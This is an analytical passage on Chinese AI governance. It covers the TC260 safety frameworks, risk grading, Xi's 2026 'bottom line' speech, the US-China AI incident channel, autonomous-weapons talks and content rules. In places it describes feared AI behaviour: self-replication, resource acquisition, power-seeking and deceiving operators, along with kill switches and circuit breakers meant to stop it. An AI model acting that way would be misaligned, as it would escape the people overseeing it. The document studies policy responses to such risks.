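The rule on training data is the closest thing to a prohibition in Framework 1.0's technical measures. It states in firm language what developers must keep out of the data. But it doesn't define "sensitive", so a developer can't tell whether a university textbook on nuclear physics must be excluded. It also doesn't specify who would inspect the data.

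### What Framework 2.0 adds

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), in China Daily, reports that the drafters say in their preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" since the first edition. They had in mind reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and had made AI much more capable, and small, efficient models that anyone could download, which had made AI much easier to deploy.

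#### Loss of control

Framework 2.0 adds a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity law and policy at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the principle is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and to keep AI firmly under human control.

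A new appendix on trustworthy AI contains the most specific wording. Sheehan and Singer quote its first item, which calls for a human control system "at critical stages of AI systems" so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". This partly restores what Framework 1.0 left out of its principles. The Initiative's requirement was broader, because it said AI must always remain under human control. The appendix asks for control only at critical stages, and someone has to decide which stages those are. But an engineer can build a control system more easily than ensure that humans are always in control.

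Framework 2.0 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". In engineering, a circuit breaker cuts the current automatically once it passes a set limit, while a person has to trigger a one-click control. Geopolitechs lists "kill switches" among the new technical measures. Framework 1.0 had described AI seizing control without proposing a way to stop it, and these mechanisms address that gap.

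The description of the danger has changed less. In the sentence Jiang quotes, Framework 2.0 again describes AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. It adds that sudden "leaps" in intelligence, beyond anyone's expectation, "cannot be excluded".

"Loss of control" has more than one meaning in these texts. In Framework 1.0, TC260 used it for ordinary failures, such as a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool that malfunctions after an attack. Framework 2.0 applies it to AI that escapes human direction, and also to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons. The texts don't seem to include the definition of *shikong* (loss of control) that Tsinghua CISS found missing. A principle against losing control could therefore cover a faulty car or the end of human rule, and a regulator would presumably want to respond to these differently.

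#### Weapons knowledge

Framework 2.0 notes that developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The framework warns that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to acquire know-how and even to design and make weapons, "undermining existing control regimes", as quoted by Jiang.

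Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. They cite excluding sensitive training data as one of the countermeasures, but Framework 1.0 already has that measure in nearly the same words.

It also fits the new explanation badly. If broad training inevitably takes in some of this knowledge, filtering can't remove all of it, and a model that looks things up can find what its developers kept out of the training data. The countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote applies to training data and doesn't limit a model's output. A stricter rule would forbid releasing any model that gives real help with such weapons, however it got the knowledge.

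#### Open models

An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run and change it. Chinese companies publish many of them. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open models. One risk is that a flaw in an open model spreads to everything other developers build on it. Another is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

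Framework 1.0 covered the first of these in a short entry on reusing models. The more serious addition is criminals retraining a model for their own purposes. The proposed remedy is to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from foundation and open-source models, but Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment would not stop someone who adds dangerous behaviour on purpose.

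A kill switch is also less effective for open-weight models, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that others have downloaded. If the drafters wanted a bottom line for open models, they would have to apply it before a developer releases the weights, for example by listing abilities that the model must not have.

The main changes on dangerous AI are these:

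| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human control | An ethical risk, last in the catalogue | A new principle, and an appendix that puts human control first |
| Means of stopping a system | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
| Weapons knowledge | Keep sensitive data out of training; trace end use | Keep sensitive data out of training; explains the danger from training and retrieval |
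| Open models | Flaws can pass to models built on them | Criminals can also train malicious models |
| Grading | Grade AI systems | Also grade risks, on five levels |

Framework 2.0 also has a whole new category for the wider effects of AI on society, such as lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. (Geopolitechs attributes this category to Framework 1.0 as well, but TC260's text has only two, for risks inherent in the technology and risks in its applications.)

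### How the risk grading works

Framework 1.0 only outlined how to grade AI systems. TC260 proposed sorting them by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to their level of risk. It also proposed registering systems in specific industries and any system whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but gave no figure for the threshold. The operator of a system that crossed it would have to register the system and protect its safety from design to maintenance, but crossing it would not make the system illegal.

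The newer method grades risks as well as systems. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards, gives the criteria and the levels. A grader would proceed roughly like this:

1. Consider the application: what people use the system for, and in what setting.
2. Consider the system's level of intelligence.
3. Consider the scale of use.
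4. Assign one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious risk.
5. Choose safety measures suited to that level.

The fifth step is the least developed. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer reports a specific consequence for any level. There is probably no ban at the top level, because an analyst would hardly have left out what would be the scale's most striking feature. The Carnegie researchers describe the system as high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and note that the drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it.

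Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications. If the levels are to have fixed consequences, this standard or the sector regulators' own rules would be the natural place to set them out.

#### An invented example

Suppose a provincial power company wants to install an AI agent that forecasts demand and switches parts of the grid on and off without waiting for an engineer. The application is sensitive because a mistake could cut power to hospitals. The agent's intelligence is fairly high because it plans and acts on its own, although it does only one kind of work. The scale is large because a province may have 50 million people.

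A cautious grader might rate the risk as "major", the fourth level, while another might choose "considerable" because the agent's abilities are narrow. The three criteria alone don't resolve that disagreement, which is presumably one reason TC260 wants a formal standard.

If a university class runs the same agent on a simulated grid, the risk is probably "low". The agent is just as intelligent, but only thirty students use it and nobody depends on the result. The grade applies to a use of the model, so it can change even when the model doesn't.

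The guidance would set fairly demanding conditions for running the power company's agent, but none of them would prevent the company from installing it. Under Framework 1.0, the agent would be a candidate for registration because of its industry, and it should have emergency controls. For sensitive sectors like this one, Asia Growth Partners lists regular audits, backup plans, human supervision and readiness to switch to manual operation.

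#### What the grading can miss

Grading by use works well for the power company but less well for the dangers in the new loss-of-control principle. An experimental model inside a laboratory has few users and no public application, so two of the three criteria lower its grade. But a model that could copy itself to other computers would be dangerous even in a laboratory. To grade such a model highly, the grader would have to let its level of intelligence outweigh the other two criteria.

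A system's grade could also lag behind its abilities, which the drafters think may jump without warning. Because the measures depend on the grade, an operator could still be following the guidance for a lower level when its model already belonged at the highest. A flat prohibition on a system copying itself would apply from the start and wouldn't depend on a new grade, although someone would still have to detect the breach.

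ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance*, in a comparison with Framework 2.0, notes that the European Union's AI Act calls its category for banned practices "prohibited". That name includes the legal consequence, whereas the name of the top Chinese level, "extremely serious risk", describes only how severe the risk is, not what should be done about it.

### Does anything trigger a halt?

The Frameworks do better on the first of the three tests than on the other two. They name some feared events quite precisely, including AI that copies itself and AI that helps terrorists build weapons, but they mostly treat these as risks to manage. The clearest example of something developers shouldn't do at all is training on weapons data.

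The thresholds are missing or vague. Framework 1.0 refers to "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity. Framework 2.0 has five levels whose boundaries have yet to be set by a standard, and it refers to "extreme situations" in which an operator might use a circuit breaker. An automatic circuit breaker needs an exact limit, and the frameworks appear to leave that number for whoever builds one to choose.

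The circuit breaker is the closest either text comes to a shutdown, but it is only a recommendation to have a switch, with no duty to use it. The appendix on trustworthy AI leaves the final decision to humans but doesn't specify which humans. A company might want to keep a profitable service running when a regulator wants to stop it. Sheehan and Singer point out that, for the Party, AI escaping human control would also mean AI escaping the Party's control, so officials would be unlikely to leave such a decision to a company for long. Any power to overrule the company would have to come from a binding law or regulation, since the Framework can't provide it.

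### A bottom line in a commentary

The clearest statement that Framework 2.0 holds a bottom line comes from Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has published its own risk thresholds. Jiang reports that Wang, in a commentary on the CAC's website, described Framework 2.0 as guarding a bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang saw a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to ensuring that technology stays under human control.

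Wang's bottom line is easy to mistake for the Framework's own language in Jiang's article, which moves between quotations from the Framework and remarks by Wang and Hong. The article gives the bottom line twice, both times in Wang's words.

Expert explanations still carry some weight. The CAC guided the drafting and published Wang's explanation on its own site, so it presumably had no strong objection to it. Sheehan and Singer treat such explainers as useful evidence of how influential scholars read the text, and as an imperfect guide to future regulation. They cite Hong, who counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

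Wang's bottom line, like food security in the farmland rules, consists of outcomes that the state must preserve. People would still need a separate line that specifies what they must not do. His bottom line includes both humanity's survival and social stability, a phrase that Chinese officials also use when they censor the internet. An AI system could cross it by killing people or, on a broad reading, by spreading political rumours. These dangers call for very different thresholds, and the remarks that Jiang reports don't give a threshold for either.

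### Written for China or for the world?

The Frameworks can show whether Beijing prefers grading to prohibition only if they are mainly domestic documents.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is primarily for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and that it doesn't lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement. The drafters released it at a thoroughly domestic event, when they could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and the first edition had led to standards that apply inside China. Sheehan and Singer also considered evidence that the frameworks were meant for an international audience. TC260 published official English translations of both versions, linked them to the Initiative and called for countries to share information on threats.

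Sheehan and Singer think China's AI policy community hopes that standards and model evaluations will protect the public without burdensome new regulation. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. If they are right, the Frameworks support the view that Beijing likes adjustable rules for their own sake, because the drafters chose to grade risks even though they had no foreign governments to win over.

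This is limited evidence, because TC260 writes technical guidance and has no power to outlaw an AI model, so its documents are unlikely to contain many bans. The Frameworks list politically sensitive content as a risk to manage, like the others, although Sheehan and Singer identify control of such content as the main driver of China's *binding* AI rules. TC260's guidance can therefore treat a danger mildly while Chinese law regulates it much more strictly.

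## What have Xi Jinping and Chinese diplomats said about an AI bottom line?

In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on all countries to 筑牢安全底线, "build a solid safety bottom line", for AI. He didn't say where the line lies, and he didn't use the term "red line" (*hongxian*). The official English version translates his phrase as "the line of security", so searching it for "bottom line" finds nothing. Two months later, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI, but neither government used "bottom line" or "red line" to describe it.

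### Before the speech

Chinese leaders and envoys had spoken about AI several times before. China addressed the UN Security Council on the subject in July 2023 and September 2025. Premier Li Qiang (not the scholar Li Qiang, who wrote Tsinghua's study of AI risk terms) spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. Xi led study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leading body, in April 2025 and January 2026.

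The study sessions are poor evidence of exact wording. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, points out that outsiders see only summaries of the sessions. She adds that in January 2026 Xi warned of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) while discussing future technologies in general.

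The WAIC speech is better evidence because China published the full text in Chinese and English. It shows that by July 2026 Xi was willing to use the bottom-line phrase in front of foreign leaders, but not that he was using it for the first time. The presidents and prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did the UN Secretary-General.

### What Xi said on 17 July 2026

Xi offered four recommendations to "all countries" (各国). The second is about risk, and the bilingual text from Yunnan province's foreign affairs office sets out the Chinese and the official English side by side. Xi said that AI should be a tool people can trust and that its risks deserve close attention. He then listed what countries should do:

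- promote the building of systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response
- build a solid safety bottom line
- guard against abuse and malicious use
- ensure that AI always remains under human control.

In Chinese these are consecutive short clauses, with nothing to show how they relate. The last two could explain the bottom line, which would then be fairly definite and rule out malicious use and AI outside human control. Or they could be separate tasks, with the bottom line meaning safety in general. Official Chinese often strings together parallel phrases like these, which slightly favours the second reading, but the grammar allows both.

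Even on the more definite reading, Xi named only two broad things to avoid, malicious use and the loss of human control. Like the identical line in the Chair's Statement, his line specifies no threshold or enforcer.

He was specific on other subjects in the same speech, promising 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

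The speech doesn't contain the ordinary verb for "forbid" (禁止) either. Xi's strongest verb was "oppose" (反对). In the sentence right after the one on human control, he asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. He named no country, but American limits on chip sales are the obvious target. He also said that AI "should not" (不应该) erode the diversity of civilisations. As in the Initiative of 2023, the firmest language is about how states treat one another rather than about dangerous systems.

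### What the English changes

| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 筑牢安全底线 | Build a solid safety (or security) bottom line | "strengthen the line of security" |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | Ensure that AI always remains under human control | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| 内生和衍生风险 | Risks that arise within AI and risks that derive from it | "inherent and secondary risks" |
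| 坚持发展和安全并重 | Give equal weight to development and to safety (or security) | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

The official English version of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) preserves the meaning of the human-control sentence but translates "bottom line" as "line of security", which sounds like a line of defence and loses the idea of a minimum. It also adds "in order to" before the phrase, so that the laws and monitoring systems exist to strengthen the line. The Chinese doesn't make that link explicit.

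The fourth row of the table matters more for judging China's priorities. Xi described a balance in which development counts as much as *anquan* (safety or security). In the English version, development is only the context, so China seems to put safety first. An English reader would therefore underrate Xi's bottom line and overrate his general emphasis on safety.

Shorter versions leave out more. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the phrase "the line of security". Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) omits the clause but keeps human control and the complaint about national security.

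Neither summary includes the passage on loss of control. The Chinese news report in the People's Daily's overseas edition also omits it, going from Xi's promises of aid to his closing courtesies, so translation isn't the reason. Whoever condensed the speech apparently thought the bottom line was worth keeping but the warning wasn't. That is a small reason not to assume the warning was central, though summaries often cut the end of a speech.

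### The "security baseline" of the day before

On 16 July, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian answered a question about foreign coverage of the conference. The Economist had called China's open-source AI a "trap". According to Global Times (2026), a Party-owned newspaper, Lin said all parties should bridge the digital and intelligence divide, "firmly uphold the security baseline" and improve global governance.

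This is probably the phrase Xi used the next day. "Baseline" is a common English translation of *dixian*, and the consultancy used it in translating Framework 1.0. The phrases Lin used around it also match Xi's speech, which contains 弥合数智鸿沟 (bridge the digital and intelligence divide) and 完善全球治理 (improve global governance). A spokesperson would naturally use the same approved phrases the day before a leader's address. The verb is less certain because "firmly uphold" could translate 筑牢 (make solid) or a verb closer to "guard", such as 守牢, and only the Chinese transcript would show which.

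If the match is right, two official translators gave the same Chinese words two English forms within a day, and neither wrote "bottom line".

Spokespeople don't always use the phrase "bottom line". On 4 November, Mao Ning rejected a British claim that China's AI posed a cyber threat. She said AI must remain "safe, reliable and controllable", according to Global Times' English report, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), which doesn't use the words "bottom line" or "baseline". She also called for new international rules, made under the United Nations, on cybersecurity risks from AI. That request is more concrete than anything in Lin's answer, although Mao didn't say what the rules should forbid.

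### "Loss of control" and "inherent" risks

Near the end of the speech, Xi returned to the dangers of AI. He said that the faster AI develops, the more firmly countries must keep it directed towards good ends, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control.

The official English version keeps the three tasks but drops Xi's point in Chinese that precautions should increase with the speed of the technology. This point is close to the Initiative's "agile governance" and unlike a fixed prohibition. Xi's word for the extent of regulation, 尺度, means a yardstick or measure, and getting it precisely right means avoiding too much regulation as well as too little.

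In the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", "inherent" (内生) risks come from inside the technology, such as a model that behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. The word translated as "secondary", 衍生, means "derived", though the English makes these risks sound less important. The Chair's Statement from the same conference suggests that they derive from how AI is applied. Its point on AI agents calls for better *inherent* safety in the agents themselves and for ways to resolve risks *derived* from their applications.

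The pair seems to separate faults in a model from harm that follows when people use it. Framework 1.0, which came from a technical committee, had already sorted its risks in much the same way in 2024, and Xi brought that distinction into a leader's speech.

### How specialists read the speech

Arcesati considers the mention of *shikong* (loss of control) the most interesting new element. "Controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, she writes, but it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Loss of control probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, and this was Xi's first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. Both editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework had already discussed it.

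She doubts, however, that the phrase shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. She sees the word "inherent" as a possible sign of such concern, but cites as counterevidence an essay that the Party's leading theoretical journal published the day before the speech. If the essay reflects official thinking, the Party is moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose this kind of control even if every model did exactly what its users asked.

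Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives more weight to where Xi placed AI safety in his remarks. She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in passing. This time it was the second of four recommendations and included an early-warning system. Xi had also spent more time on AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift".

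Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models having nearly caught up. While they lagged, officials could regulate applications and treat the dangers of the most advanced models as someone else's problem. Now that China wants to lead on AI governance, it has a reason to show that it shares foreign concerns, including those of the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere and whether action will follow. She notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on.

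Lu's argument makes the absence of "red line" more noticeable. If Xi wanted to reassure the signatories, it was the obvious term, and their appeal was only ten months old. He chose a phrase that Chinese officials already use for many other subjects. Perhaps he wanted to show general concern without making a specific commitment, or perhaps his speechwriters were using familiar language. Either would be compatible with the shift in attitude that Lu describes.

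Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects regulators to tighten the rules, starting with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may release. She bases this on Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response. But Xi addressed that call to all countries, and said only that China was "continuously improving" its own rules. Her forecast is still reasonable, because Chinese officials take direction from a leader's speeches wherever he gives them, but Xi did not announce new regulation in this one.

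Schaefer also notes that Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI despite the growing risks of releasing powerful models. Stricter release rules would test that commitment.

These readings conflict less than they appear to. Lu and Schaefer describe how much attention safety now gets, while Arcesati asks which danger Xi has in mind. Xi could care a great deal about control without worrying about alignment. Testing models before release for deceiving their operators or copying themselves would be some evidence that he does worry about alignment. Tests only for political content or leaked technology would suggest that he doesn't.

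None of the forum's five contributors comments on the bottom line. These specialists in Chinese policy evidently found *shikong* more notable than *dixian*, as one would expect if *dixian* is a stock phrase.

### The dialogue with the United States

China's talks with the United States show how its leaders handle AI risk when they have to agree on wording with one other powerful government. The current AI talks began in September 2026, during trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

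Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", as President Trump wanted. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (as translated in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

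Neither "red line" nor "bottom line" appears in the announced terms of the dialogue. The nearest American word is "guardrails". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but such an exchange doesn't oblige anyone to stop a model that fails a test.

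#### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and it needs its own threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

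An AI agent that entered a hospital's network and left without damaging anything would trigger the channel under Triolo's rule but probably not under Chan's. The September announcements don't define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

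Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States should first settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control (严重失控). It says they should then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

These nearly match the three tests, and they go well beyond anything in Xi's speech. But the account has no authority to set China's negotiating position, and it was proposing rules for reporting loss of control. A government could meet every one of them by promptly notifying the other side after each accident, whereas a red line would require it to prevent the accident.

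#### The Shenzhen meeting and after

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it stays under human control. This repeats the Initiative's sentence. The newspaper doesn't mention a bottom line, but a Bulgarian summary is weak evidence of Xi's wording in Chinese.

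The same meeting may have produced a firmer commitment, though only the American account of it is clear. Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, and that AI shouldn't operate autonomously in major military operations. United Daily News carried his remarks from Reuters in *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識*. If China confirmed this commitment, it would be the closest thing to a red line in the dialogue, because it specifies what is ruled out. It would also be broader than the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But it doesn't define "major", and neither country could easily check the other's compliance.

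BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. A minimum would be close to the dictionary sense of *dixian*. But BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase does not appear in 24 Chasa's account of the meeting or in Bessent's remarks, so the two sides may not have agreed on that wording.

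United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November as part of the trade talks. It is unclear whether it took place as planned. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By then the dialogue had produced a channel in principle and a schedule for more talks, but no published duty on any developer in either country.

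## Where does China accept flat prohibitions on AI, at home and abroad?

China accepts some flat prohibitions on AI, and they don't depend on the terms "red line" or "bottom line". At home, regulators ban AI services from generating certain kinds of content and can suspend a service that does so. Abroad, China has proposed a treaty against one kind of autonomous weapon, but defined that kind so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

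### Autonomous weapons

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts does most of the detailed work.

China set out its position on autonomous weapons most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022). It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The UN issued the paper only in English, and the text contains neither "red line" nor "bottom line".

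China listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. For a weapon with "all of the five", it suggested a legal ban modelled on the convention's protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol is a precedent for banning a weapon early, because states adopted it in 1995, before armies had made much use of such lasers.

#### An invented drone

Suppose an army sends a small explosive drone over a town. Its software looks for people who seem to be carrying rifles, and the drone dives at the first one it finds. No operator approves the attack, and nobody can call the drone back because it has no radio link.

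| Characteristic | China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, there is no way to stop it | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for rifles |
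| Evolution | It learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

The drone has only three of the five characteristics, so the proposed ban wouldn't cover it, even if it mistook a farmer's shovel for a rifle. If the manufacturer reprogrammed it to attack anything warm that moved, it would have four, and the ban still wouldn't apply. It would have all five only if it also began to learn in unexpected ways. The manufacturer could then exempt it again by adding a radio switch that lets an operator call off the attack, even if nobody ever used the switch.

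A ban this narrow barely restricts armies, because commanders have no obvious use for a weapon that they can't stop, that attacks their own soldiers as readily as the enemy's, and that changes in unexpected ways. The laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the test leaves out a wide range of autonomous weapons, many of which Beijing is developing.

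China tied the treaty to weapons with all five characteristics, although it introduced them with the phrase "include but not limited to", which might suggest a loose list of alternatives. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* also describes the five as a package. If diplomats added a sixth characteristic on the same terms, the ban would cover even fewer weapons.

#### Neither acceptable nor banned

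The drone isn't acceptable by China's definition either. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. The drone fails at least the first two conditions. China's paper therefore neither permits it nor proposes a treaty against it.

China warned that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defence, and it did not propose banning every weapon that isn't acceptable. Such a ban would have closed the gap with a strict rule, much closer to the scientists' idea of a red line. For acceptable weapons, China supported "tiered and categorized regulation" and left each country to choose its own measures, the same approach it takes to civilian AI.

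Others at the talks wanted broader bans. One proposal that Reaching Critical Will describes would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It might cover the drone, although the army could argue that the officer who ordered the launch was responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The ICRC's ban would clearly cover the drone, which hunts people.

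#### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Mako found that China kept its five-part test through the experts' 2025 sessions. In October 2025 its delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a legally binding agreement "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said governments should first seek consensus on what these weapons are and which of them to regulate. That condition is substantive, but it has no deadline, and any country can keep it from being met by disputing the definition.

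On 6 November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging progress towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) gave details of the country's help with clearing landmines but mentioned neither the "unacceptable" category nor a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, gave a lecture at the University of Geneva in April 2026. People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (2026) reports that he spoke of putting people first and using AI for good, but it mentions no prohibition.

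The expert group made more progress in September 2026, when it agreed on a report with elements for a possible agreement. These include a requirement for human control and judgment, so that attacks comply with international law. On the final day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair said the group would identify the weapons under discussion by what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. A weapon still counts if people choose a category of targets and the system decides which members of it to attack.

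The hypothetical drone would very likely count on that basis, since the army chose the category "people with rifles" and the software selected the person. But the group was defining its subject, not deciding what to ban. Turkey stated for the record that it read each "must" in the text as restating existing duties.

China welcomed the report. The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, China's delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), also an automatic transcript. The next day he asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work, according to the United Nations' transcript of that session. He named no weapon that states should forbid in either statement. Russia's delegate was more negative and saw no convincing argument for any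 new prohibition.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia, and China was one of nine that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over two years. Its legal status remains open, and the experts may recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). China did not block the agreement, although it could have. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. China is more open to a treaty in principle than either country, but it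 has twice declined to vote for resolutions pressing for one.

Judged by the three tests from the farmland case, China's proposed ban names what it forbids clearly, and much more clearly than the Initiative, which calls only for prudence in military AI. The threshold is only partly clear. An engineer can check whether a weapon has a working stop command, but "exceeding human expectations" depends on whose expectations count. China itself encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. China proposed no inspector or penalty, and Mako notes that it reveals very little about how it reviews its own new weapons.

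### The decision to use nuclear weapons

According to the White House, Xi and Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is close to the Initiative's wording.

The sentence on nuclear weapons is firmer than anything in China's general proposals on AI because it reserves a specific decision for humans. But it only records what two leaders affirmed at a meeting. It isn't a treaty, so it creates no legal duty, and a later president could abandon it without formally withdrawing from anything. Its strength also depends on the Chinese wording, since "need" can translate either a strict requirement or a milder "should".

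The statement passes the first test. It needs no numerical threshold, because a single launch decision by a machine would breach it. But it is hard to say where the "decision" begins. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, judge that it was real, recommend a response and choose the targets, leaving an officer two minutes to approve. A human would have made the decision, but with little chance to question the system's conclusions. The statement doesn't mention any of those earlier steps.

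It fails the third test because neither country assigned anyone to check compliance. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret assets, so outside inspection would be very hard to arrange.

The closest later commitment is the one on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. It would cover the steps leading up to a nuclear launch as well as the launch, but the evidence for it still comes from the American account.

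### What AI services may not do in China

China's domestic bans are binding. In July 2023 the CAC, China's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

Article 4 lists content that such services must not generate (不得生成). Much of the list protects the state, covering content that incites subversion of state power, the overthrow of the socialist system or separatism, or that harms national security or the country's image. The rest mainly protects social order and includes the promotion of terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred, as well as violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. Article 10 adds a duty to keep minors from becoming overly dependent on the services.

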